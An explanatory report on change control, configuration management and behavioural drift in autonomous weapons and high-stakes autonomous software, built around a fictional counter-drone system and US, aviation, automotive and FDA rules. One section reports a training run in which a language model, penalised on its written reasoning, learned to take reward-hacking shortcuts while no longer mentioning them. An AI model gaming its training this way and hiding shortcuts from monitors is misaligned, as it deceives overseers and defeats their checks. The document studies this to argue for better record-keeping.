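# Change control and review for autonomous weapons and other high-stakes autonomous software

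## What changes in autonomous software, and what drift is

Change control is the set of procedures engineers use to propose, review, approve and record changes to a product already in service. It matters most where a mistake can kill, as in aircraft, driverless cars and weapons that find their own targets. An official approves one version of such a system. Afterwards, programmers patch its code, data scientists retrain its models on new recordings, and crews adjust its settings. After enough of these changes, the system in use is substantially different from the one the official approved.

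A single bad change is comparatively easy to catch because something visibly stops working. Slow change is harder to catch because each version can differ only slightly from the one before and pass its check, while the system's behaviour moves a long way from what the official agreed to. It is much less certain that the practices of the car and aircraft industries catch slow change, or that they would catch it in a weapon.

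### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Many debates about these weapons start from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can break off an attack but does not have to approve it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking candidates, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the munition in its last seconds.

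Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on who chooses the target and has little to do with technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

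The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. By this the Department of Defense means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that a human still chose the targets.

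A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has been negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair explains that a weapon still fits this description if people specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks objects within that class. None of this is binding yet. Anews reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to two more years of work and left open whether any new rules will bind them.

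How people use a weapon can also determine its category. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. But Just Security, citing a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, reports that an operator makes the final decision on each target, so a drone that could be autonomous is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon is operating autonomously. The makers of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone say that a human carries out its precision strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that it had attacked on its own. This complicates change control, because a commander can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by removing one step from the operating procedure, without any change to its code.

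### Software that only recommends

Much targeting software does not fire weapons. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to whatever looks unusual. Directive 3000.09, which sets rules on weapon autonomy, applies only to weapon systems, so it usually doesn't cover tools of this kind.

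Weapons and the software that analysts use still change in the same ways. Suppose engineers install the same learned component, a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, in a weapon and in an analyst's display. After they retrain it, it begins to mistake water trucks for rocket launchers. The weapon attacks a truck, while the analyst sees a truck with the wrong label and may well notice the error, given enough time and another source of information. But the analyst has no such chance if the software stops showing an object altogether.

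To close the gap, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, that the definition of an autonomous weapon system should include any software that can select and engage targets without a human, even if it runs far from the munition it commands. According to Just Security, it is unclear how to classify software that plans and proposes attacks. The boundary may soon matter more because the April 2026 US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Even the wider definition would exclude a tool that only advises, so the case for controlling changes to such a tool has to rest on the harm its errors can cause rather than on its legal classification.

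### A fictional counter-drone system

In an invented example, a system guards an air base against small drones. Radar and cameras track whatever flies nearby, and a learned component scores how likely each object is to be hostile. When the score passes a set threshold, the system declares the object hostile and launches an interceptor, unless the operator stops it within a few seconds. This makes the system an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

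Its makers retrain the learned component every month on new recordings. They also keep a reference test set, a fixed collection of recorded objects that people have identified. The set contains hostile drones, friendly drones, birds, hobbyists' quadcopters and light aircraft. At first approval, the system wrongly declared 1.0% of the non-hostile objects in the set hostile, an error called a false declaration. Missing a hostile drone is a separate error with its own rate. The 1.0% applies only to the test set, and the mix of objects over a real base may be different.

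### What can change after approval

Very little of the counter-drone system stays fixed once it is in service.

- Code: a programmer patches the tracking software so that it no longer loses an object when two flight paths cross. As a side effect, a gull that passes close to a drone sometimes inherits the drone's history.
- Model weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets: engineers round them off so that the network runs faster, and some borderline birds now score as hostile.
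- Training data: the monthly batch includes recordings from a model-aircraft club, and a tired annotator has labelled several of the planes as hostile.
- Decision thresholds: during a week of attacks a technician lowers the score at which the system declares an object hostile. It catches more drones and makes more false declarations.
- Target libraries, the stored descriptions against which the software matches what it detects: an intelligence officer adds a commercial delivery drone that the enemy has begun to arm. Every innocent delivery drone of that model now matches too.
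- Sensors and processors: a supplier discontinues the camera, and its replacement renders dusk slightly darker than the recordings on which the network trained.
- Operating area: the unit moves the system from a desert base to a coastal airfield, where there are far more large birds.
- Operator procedures: a commander who is short of staff lets one person supervise two systems at once, which halves the attention that each launch gets.

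Different people make these changes, and only some of them think they are changing software. A patch normally passes through a development team with its own checks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a US instruction, in effect since September 2026, under which a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. But a technician can change a threshold in a minute, and the engineers may never see a relocation order. An organisation that strictly controls only its code will miss the other seven kinds of change listed above.

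### Three kinds of drift

Behavioural drift is a slow change in what a system does, made up of steps that are each too small to raise an alarm. It has three forms, which differ in where the change comes from.

Release drift builds up over a series of approved versions. Each month the makers of the counter-drone system retrain it and compare the new version with the previous month's. The new version makes slightly more false declarations, but the difference is within tolerance, so they approve it. After a year they have approved twelve small increases without anyone deciding to accept the total increase.

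Field drift occurs when conditions in the field change while the software version stays the same. For example, autumn migration brings species that hardly appear in the training data, or the enemy learns that slow, wavering flight tends to get a drone through, and more pilots adopt it each week. Machine-learning engineers often use "drift" for a change in the input data alone, which is one cause of field drift.

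Practice drift is a change in how people use the system. The manual tells operators of the counter-drone system to check the camera picture before they allow a launch. After the system has been right every time for some weeks, they only glance at the picture, and after some months they look at it only when they have time. The software and the birds have not changed, but more false declarations now lead to a launch.

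A sudden fault, unlike drift, has a clear start. If an update makes the tracker crash, or a cracked lens makes the system mistake every cloud for a target, the crew notices within hours. The remedy is often simple, such as going back to the last version that worked. With drift there may be no such version, since every step was acceptable when someone approved it. A change in the field can also be too abrupt to count as drift, as when a new decoy defeats the system overnight.

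The Department of Defense's definition of failure is broad enough to include all of this. It covers any degradation of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, coding errors, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations. But the definition does not help anyone notice a failure that develops over eighteen months.

The three forms of drift can also lead to one another. If operators grow careless about checking launches, and the makers use the operators' decisions as labels for the next month's training, practice drift causes release drift. The model will have learned accurately from bad labels, so someone who looks only at the software may miss the cause.

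### The order of the work

Engineers who control changes well follow a fairly fixed order. They record exactly what is in service, which gives them a baseline, the approved set of versions they compare later ones against. They classify each proposed change by how much it could affect. They certify the software by showing an authority that it meets a required standard, and they try to limit what any one change can affect. People who did not build the system then review it, including lawyers if it is a weapon. Testers repeat old tests on the new version to check whether anything has become worse. Someone compares each version with those from months and years earlier, as well as with the one just before it. Crews and engineers monitor the system in use, and the responsible authority uses the results to decide whether to release the next version or withdraw the current one.

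Programmes do not always plan for the whole sequence. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons for the Pentagon, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use. The sample is small compared with the several hundred projects under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, monitoring is the only one of these steps that can catch field drift directly, because field drift produces no new version to review or test.

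Cars and aircraft are the usual models for this work because both industries have long experience changing safety-critical software under public rules, and because investigators publish their findings after serious accidents. Car and aircraft fleets also log so much ordinary operation that a gradual decline in performance might show up in the data.

Weapons lack several of these advantages. Drone pilots, unlike pedestrians near an autonomous car, have every reason to study what gets shot down and what gets through. Their adaptation causes steady field drift towards whatever the system handles worst. Ground truth, meaning what an object really was, is also scarce, because an object that the interceptor hits may come down in fragments or out of reach, and one that the system ignores flies away. The makers of the counter-drone system can measure the rate of false declarations exactly on their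 reference test set but may have only a rough idea of the rate at the base.

Secrecy makes it harder to learn from other people's mistakes. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed lethal autonomous weapons, so a public record of how such weapons changed in service is unlikely to exist.

Reviewers also face time pressure, which in counter-drone work is now official policy. A September 2026 memorandum by the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days after reviewers receive the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a further memorandum of November 5 tells officials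 to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". There is reason to hurry, because unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers and a base without defences is in danger. The memoranda concern the approval and use of equipment more than routine software updates. But a reviewer who wants another month to find out why a retrained model has become slightly worse will probably feel the same pressure, and can justify the delay only by pointing to a small decline in performance.

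## Recording exactly what is fielded

A reviewer who wants to know why a retrained model has become worse must first find out exactly what changed, which is possible only if someone recorded the versions of everything in service before and after. Engineers call this record-keeping, together with the approvals that go with it, configuration management. It is decades older than machine learning, and most of it carries over to autonomous weapons without much trouble. Learned components are harder to manage because their behaviour depends on things ordinary software does not have, such as training data.

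### The procedure

The most widely used general standard is EIA-649, from the engineering body SAE International. The current edition, *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), divides configuration management into five functions: planning, identifying what to control, managing changes, tracking status, and auditing. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2020), better known as MIL-HDBK-61B, advises American programme managers on how to do this work. The department has since issued a revision, 61B(1). The handbook is only guidance and does not bind contractors, but a programme can bind its supplier by writing requirements from SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020) into the contract.

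Engineers first choose the configuration items, the things whose exact versions they will record and that nobody may change without approval. Anything they leave off the list, such as a decision threshold, can change without anyone breaking a rule.

In the baseline, each item has a name and a version number, and each file also has a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so anyone can check whether two copies are identical by comparing their hashes. Carmakers keep a related label, the software identifiers of UN Regulation 156.

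Anyone who wants to change an item must submit a request. Under Part 8 of the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, on supporting processes (second edition, 2018), a request needs an identifier, a date, a reason, an exact description of the change and the configuration it would alter. The request goes to a change control board, which typically includes engineers, testers, safety specialists and someone who represents the users. The board considers the likely effects and approves the request, rejects it or asks for more work. The Department of Defense's *Configuration Control* (1988) already described these steps, from a written proposal through review and decision to installation, updated records and a check that someone had made the change.

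Sometimes a unit needs to depart from the baseline for a while without changing it. The Pentagon has a separate form for this, the request for variance, listed among revised forms in the DSP Journal (2015), a defence magazine on standardisation. During a week of attacks, the commander of the air base could request a lower threshold for seven days. The end date matters because an emergency setting becomes the normal one if nobody reverses it.

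Someone also has to keep track of which version each system carries. SAE International points out that several approved configurations of one product can be in different phases of life at the same time. If forty bases own the counter-drone system and some take three months to install an update, several versions will be in use at once. An analyst who compares false declarations between bases needs to know which version made each one. Otherwise the analyst may attribute a difference to the local birds when the software caused it. The simplest solution is for the system to log its version number with every declaration.

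Finally, auditors compare the fielded system with the records. In a functional audit, they check whether it performs as specified, and in a physical audit, whether it matches its documentation.

Aerospace engineers apply all of these controls only to some items. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for software in civil aircraft, has two control categories. Items in the first, such as the program that runs on the aircraft, need baselines, problem reports, reviewed changes and formal release. Items in the second, such as test results, need only an identity, protection against unauthorised changes and safe storage from which engineers can retrieve them. For some items, the category depends on how dangerous a software failure would be. This is a sensible way to save effort. For a learned component, the training data probably belongs in the first category, because it determines behaviour much as source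 code does. Logs from the training computer could go in the second.

### What a learned component adds

The standards can cover training data even where they do not mention it. According to SAE International's *Configuration Management Acquisition Requirements for Aeronautics and Space* (2024), configuration management covers "data used to produce products" as well as the products themselves. It is hard to know which data and settings to record.

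The first item to record is the model's weights, because they are what the system runs. When a programmer patches the tracking software, a reviewer can compare the two versions and see that four lines changed. Retraining changes nearly all of the model's millions of weights, and no reviewer can tell from reading them whether the model now mistakes gulls for drones. The record should therefore keep the version number of the weights together with that version's test results, since the number is of little use without them.

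A training dataset needs a frozen copy with its own hash, and a list of where each recording came from. A working folder is not enough, because people keep adding and deleting files. Deletions can matter as much as additions. An engineer who removes near-identical recordings to save time might remove most of the recordings of gulls at dusk, because they look so similar. The list also lets testers confirm that the training data contains nothing from the reference test set, since any overlap would inflate the model's score.

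Labelling rules are the instructions annotators follow when they decide what each recording contains. Suppose that under the first edition of the rules, annotators mark any small aircraft they cannot identify as "unknown", and under the second, they mark it as "hostile" if it is heading for the runway. A model trained on the same recordings under the second edition will falsely declare more aircraft hostile. If a dataset contains labels from both editions, the record has to give the edition used for each label.

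The training settings include the number of passes through the data, the size of each adjustment to the weights and the penalty for each type of error. If the makers of the counter-drone system penalize a missed drone ten times as heavily as a false declaration, and someone raises that to twelve times, the new model will probably declare more birds hostile. The settings also include the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices during training.

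Compressing a model, usually by rounding its weights, produces a different model with its own errors. The record should link the compressed file to the original and state the compression method and any data used to tune it. Otherwise a team can easily test the full-size model and ship the compressed one.

Decision thresholds and target libraries are more familiar to aerospace engineers. DO-178C has a category for data that influences a program's behaviour without changing the program, and engineers can version and control such data separately. Thresholds and target libraries both fit this category well, although each library entry also needs a source and the date someone last confirmed it.

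Unlike the counter-drone system, an analyst's tool that runs on a language model uses prompts, the written instructions given to the model. A tool told to list "vehicles that may be launchers" will return more trucks than one told to list "launchers", so the exact wording of the prompt is a configuration item. The model's exact version is also a configuration item, particularly if a company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it without changing the name.

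### Retraining on the same data

One aim of Part 8 of ISO 26262 is that engineers can identify and reproduce their work at any time. This is usually feasible for ordinary code, since the same source code and tools normally produce the same program. But a team that trains a neural network twice on the same data may well get two different models.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and many teams also flip or blur images at random to make the model more robust. Recording the random seed makes these choices repeatable, provided the software uses the random numbers in the same way each time.

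The rest comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine that keeps only four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 does the same. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. Graphics processors split a long sum among thousands of small units, and the order in which these finish can vary from run to run. A tiny difference in one weight slightly changes each later adjustment, and after a million adjustments the models from two runs can be noticeably different. A new processor or a new version of a software library can have the same effect.

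The resulting models often have similar overall error rates but make different errors. Two versions of the counter-drone model might each declare 100 of 10,000 non-hostile objects hostile, with only 60 objects in common. If a light aircraft is among the 40 errors unique to one version, fielding the other version would avoid declaring it hostile.

Engineers can often make a training run repeat exactly by fixing the seeds, the order of operations, the software and the hardware. This makes training slower, and it stops working when the old processors are no longer available. Because nobody can count on reproducing the weights, engineers should archive the weights file first, in both its original and compressed forms. They should also archive the data, labels, settings, seeds, training program, library versions and processor type. These may not recreate the model exactly, but they allow an investigator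 to change one at a time and see what difference it makes. The first approved version deserves particular care, since without it nobody can measure how much the system has changed.

### A penalty in the wrong place

A team can save the data, the seed and the weights and still fail to record the setting that explains how a model behaves. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. A shortcut is a way of scoring well in training without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the known tests and does nothing else. Engineers read the reasoning to catch shortcuts, so they do not want to train the model to omit them.

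Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose in step with the signs of them, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

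This was a small run that did not go into any production model, and one comparison is weak evidence about how other models would respond. A classifier of birds and drones also has no written reasoning to penalise. But the counter-drone system could easily have a comparable setting. For example, its training program might have an option to ignore objects the model leaves undecided. With the option on, the model can learn to leave difficult birds undecided, which lowers the measured rate of false declarations without making the model any better at telling birds from drones.

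Settings of this sort may take up a single line in a file, and an engineer who later compares two archived models could not work them out from the weights. Google could connect the silence to the penalty because it knew which run had the penalty and had a similar run without it. Anyone who had counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have seen steady improvement. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against the monitors that look for misbehaviour. Enforcing such a policy requires checking it against the recorded settings of each run. For every penalty and reward, the record should therefore state which part of the model's output it applies to.

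### Changes made by suppliers

Weapon makers buy much of the hardware and software in their weapons from other companies. New firmware from a camera company or a replacement model from a software company can change a weapon's behaviour even when its maker has changed nothing.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on June 5, 2026, requires US national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The requirement covers capability, so a supplier's promise not to send unapproved updates is arguably insufficient. A camera company that can install firmware remotely without approval has that capability even if it never uses it. The government could comply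 by holding the digital keys that authorise each installation.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, traces the clause to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen describes contract termination as the backstop if a supplier does not comply. This background may explain why the clause deals better with a company that switches a system off than with one that changes it slowly.

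The weak point is the word "materially", which is missing from the memorandum's list of definitions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) drops the word and states that no entity may be able to modify such a system without prior approval. The difference matters for drift, because under the memorandum's wording a supplier could update a learned component every month for a year without asking anyone, if each update were too small to count as material. In a summary carried by Mondaq, a law firm expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. If so, the people who draft the contracts can define the word. The safest definition would treat any change to the hash of a listed item as material. That would produce a lot of paperwork, so a programme might allow quick approval for minor changes as long as somebody counts them.

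*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a second American rule, deals with the records themselves. It comes from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, and has been in force since September 8. It applies to all software in operational use, whatever the cost, but exempts research and prototypes until they enter acquisition or service. Programmes must keep a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product, including parts from outside suppliers and whatever those parts depend on. They must also keep a machine-readable history of where the software came from and how it was built, with a verifiable chain of custody. An auditor with these records could discover that the camera's new firmware contains a different image-processing library, even if the camera company did not mention it.

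For AI, the instruction requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". Read literally, this means the AI tools that programmers use, such as the assistant that wrote part of the tracking patch. That record would be useful if the patch later failed, because developers may have to answer for AI-written code that goes wrong (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The rule may not clearly cover the data used to train a weapon's own learned component, but its stated purpose of making "AI-driven components" traceable supports that wider reading. Even then, the list omits labelling rules, training settings, seeds and thresholds, so a programme could comply fully and still be unable to explain a change like the one in Google's training run.

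### A sample record and audit

The table gives a shortened configuration record for the counter-drone system at its first approval. The last column shows what auditors found three weeks later, before the first monthly update. A full record would also give each item's change request number and the names of the people who approved it.

| Configuration item | Approved version | Found at the audit |
|---|---|---|
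| Tracking software | Version 1.0, hash 7c41 | Match |
| Model weights as trained | Model 1, hash 9e02 | Match, in the maker's archive |
| Model weights as installed | Model 1 compressed to 8 bits, hash 51bd | Match |
| Training data | Snapshot 1, hash d370, with a list of recordings | Match, in the maker's archive |
| Labelling rules | Edition 2 | Match, in the maker's archive |
| Training settings | File 1: seed 4171, library versions, processor type, what each penalty applies to | Match, in the maker's archive |
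| Decision threshold | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Target library | Edition 1: 212 entries, each with a source and date of last check | 213 entries |
| Camera | Firmware 2.1 | Firmware 2.2 |
| Operating area | Desert air base | Match |
| Operator procedure | Manual, edition 1: one operator for each system | One operator for two systems on 5 of 21 nights |
| Test result for this baseline | 1.0% false declarations on reference test set 1 | Nobody repeated the test |

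The auditors found four departures from the baseline. A technician had lowered the threshold during the week of attacks and forgotten to restore it. An intelligence officer had added a delivery drone to the target library without asking the board. The camera had automatically installed its supplier's update, the type of change Memorandum 11 should prevent. The auditors found the staffing problem only because they read the duty roster as well as the software. Configuration management is good at catching all of these with little effort, since a computer can compare the hashes every night.

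The departures also make the last row of the table out of date, because nobody has tested this combination of threshold, library and camera firmware. The 1.0% figure no longer applies to the system at the base, even on the reference test set. The board can restore the approved versions or have testers measure the new combination.

### Where the records stop helping

A matching hash proves only that a file is the approved one. Suppose the board approves firmware 2.2 because the supplier describes it as a minor improvement in sharpness. The sharper picture makes the wings of a gliding gull look more like the arms of a drone, and false declarations rise. Every later audit will still find a match. Audits also miss release drift, because the board has approved every version.

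An earlier article in the DSP Journal lists an audit trail of design decisions among the things configuration management should provide. Boards can make these records more useful by asking that each change request state its expected effect on false declarations, so that someone can later compare the expected effects with the measured ones. If twelve requests each predicted no change but false declarations rose measurably over the year, that would be a good reason to look more closely.

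Field drift does not show up in the records, because no item changes. A more promising way to find it is to keep monitoring the AI system's performance benchmarks in operation, as the Department of War requires programmes to do. Practice drift is only slightly easier to find in the records. Auditors can see from a roster that an operator is missing, but not whether the operator on duty still looks at the camera picture.

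Target data has a similar problem. An entry in a library can match its approved version exactly and still be wrong, because the thing it describes has changed. For example, the enemy may stop arming a certain model of delivery drone just as a local company starts using it. The consequences can be worse with fixed targets, since a building that was a barracks when an analyst listed it may have a different use five years later. A hash cannot detect these changes, but if each entry expires after a set period, someone has to check it again before the system may use it. The entry for a drone that is still hostile could expire in the middle of an attack, so crews need a warning well before the expiry date.

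## Deciding how much re-examination a change needs

Good records show that someone lowered a threshold or replaced a camera's firmware, but not how much of the original testing and review is now out of date. Repeating all of it for every patch would leave crews waiting months for urgent fixes. Engineers therefore sort changes by how much they could affect, and spend most of their effort on a few. A dangerous change sorted as harmless gets almost no further attention.

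### Change impact analysis

The basis for sorting changes is a change impact analysis, a written study of what a proposed change could affect and what engineers must check again. The patch that helps the counter-drone system follow objects whose paths cross is a good example of a change to study this way.

The analysis starts with a list of the configuration items that the patch alters, in this case the tracking software and its design documents. An engineer then traces everything that depends on them. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Order 8110.49 (2003), a handbook on approving aircraft software, lists what to look for, including the routes that data and commands take through the program, spare memory and processing time, inputs and outputs, and operating characteristics such as filters and limits. The patched tracking software keeps a longer history for each object, which takes more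 memory. It also adds four milliseconds to each radar sweep, which matters if the launch command has a tight deadline. Because the learned component uses an object's history to score it, the patch can change scores even though the model is unchanged.

Safety engineers then return to the hazard assessment, which lists what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what prevents it. They check whether the patch adds a hazard, makes an existing one more likely or more severe, or breaks an assumption. The old software tended to drop one of two objects when their paths crossed, so the original assessment probably doesn't mention that the software could assign a drone's history to a gull and score the gull as hostile.

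The engineers then mark which existing evidence no longer holds. Tests of the camera still count, but tests of the tracker do not. The reference test set may also need more recordings of crossing paths. Finally, the engineers propose a class for the change and give their reasons, and the change control board accepts the class or raises it.

The method depends on someone thinking of the gull. It also normally compares the new version with the current one, so it catches release drift only if the sorting rules require a comparison with earlier versions.

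### Aircraft, cars and medical software

US aviation regulations classify changes to an approved design as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method that the FAA has accepted, without first submitting data, but must support a major change with evidence that the changed aircraft still meets the rules. The regulation does not quantify "appreciable", but it classifies a change by its effect rather than its size. A one-line software change that affects how the aircraft handles is therefore major, even though ten thousand new lines in the cabin entertainment system may be minor.

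Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which version of the safety rules a changed aircraft must meet. Without it, a company could keep amending a 1960s design under 1960s rules. The change and the areas it affects must normally meet current rules. A company can use older ones if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it leaves an area unaffected, or that compliance would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

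The rule also requires the FAA to judge each change "in context with all previous relevant design changes". Advisory Circular 21.101-1B (2016), the FAA's guidance on the rule, gives the example of a company proposing to make an aircraft 5% heavier after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. If neither led to an update of the applicable rules, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%. This is the clearest provision against release drift in any of the rules discussed here. It works well for weight, because weights add up and a scale can measure them. Changes in the rate of false declarations add up too, but the rate can stay level while the errors shift from birds to light aircraft, so a weapon programme would need to keep several running totals.

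Carmakers make more of the decisions about re-examination themselves. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to run a software update management system. An approval authority inspects the system and certifies it for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify which other systems depend on the updated one and record whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved. It must also consider whether the update adds or enables functions that the vehicle lacked at approval, and whether the original test results still apply. If the approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the manufacturer applies to the authority for an extension or a new approval.

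The regulation compares each update with the vehicle as approved, not with last month's software, so a series of updates has a fixed baseline. It works less well when quality declines gradually. A retrained pedestrian detector may get slightly worse at dusk each month without adding a function or changing a listed parameter. An engineer who reads the question about test results conscientiously would repeat the dusk tests, but another could argue in good faith that a retrained detector is still the same function.

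The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest towards a method for software that changes constantly. A 2022 law lets the maker of a medical device agree on future changes with the agency in advance, in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on plans for AI-enabled software describes three parts. First, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining a model that finds lung nodules on images from a new brand of scanner. Second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, including the results a new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The maker can then release updates within the plan without a new application. It can't release a version that fails the agreed tests,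 and it may need a new application for a change outside the plan.

A plan of this kind lets officials decide in advance, without time pressure, which changes need re-examination. For the counter-drone system, the official who approves version 1.0 could also approve monthly retraining, on condition that false declarations on the reference test set never exceed 1.2%. Twelve small increases could then not add up to more than that deliberately chosen limit. The plan's value depends on its tests, though, and enemy tactics change more often than human anatomy does. A weapon's plan would therefore need an expiry date, and its test set would need fresh recordings from the field.

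### The Pentagon's senior review

The main rule for sorting American weapons by the review they need is the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapon systems twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Before development they check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, accounts for risks to non-targets and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding they look for proof that the weapon works as planned. They also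 require a demonstration that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review and go through the ordinary acquisition process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against objects (not people) in attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle by hand.
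- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as a jammer does.

The fictional counter-drone system almost certainly falls into the second group, because it protects an air base with people on it, it attacks drones, and an operator can stop each launch. So the three officials may never review it, although it can select and shoot down an aircraft without anyone's approval. The exemption is reasonable, since operators could not approve each shot in time if forty drones attacked the base. But it covers the weapon only while people use it this way, and the directive makes combatant commanders responsible for preventing unapproved modifications that would take a weapon outside its exemption.

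A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if a modified version differs substantially from the approved weapon in any of five respects:

- The system's algorithms.
- Its intended missions.
- The environments in which it is meant to operate.
- The targets it is meant to attack.
- The countermeasures that planners expect from an enemy.

The list usefully covers changes that a software team would never see, since target libraries fall under targets and a move to the coast falls under environments. But the triggers apply only to modified versions and variants. If an enemy invents a decoy and nobody alters the weapon, this clause doesn't require a new senior review. A separate requirement to monitor weapons in service covers field drift.

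The word "substantially" is hard to apply because the directive's glossary does not define it and the directive gives no number or example for it. The only elaboration is that the difference must be large enough for the weapon "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved", which helps only if the original approval described its scope precisely. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons uses "material change" as the test for repeating a safety review, but that test is no more exact in ExecutiveGov's account.

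The wording also doesn't settle how a series of small changes counts. Suppose that a weapon passed senior review and its makers have since retrained it twelve times. The text compares a modified version with the weapon "previously approved in the senior review", so on a careful reading the twelfth retraining must be compared with the original. That reading would catch release drift, but the directive doesn't require anyone to make the comparison or add up the differences. An official who looks at the twelfth request alone will see a small change to an approved weapon and can honestly answer that it is not substantially different. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the service that owns the weapon asks, and programme staff who see no substantial change have no reason to ask.

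A looser word has advantages. A rule that triggered review when 10% of the code had changed would be useless for a learned component, since retraining changes nearly all the weights and may leave behaviour almost the same. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. Vague standards usually become clearer through published decisions, as they do in courts, but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests that few are available here.

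The 2023 revision did not fix the problem either. According to Lawfare, it made clearer which weapons need extra scrutiny but changed little of substance from the 2012 original. It added nine pages, according to Breaking Defense, including a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. The chart's box on changes to a weapon repeats the phrase "substantially different".

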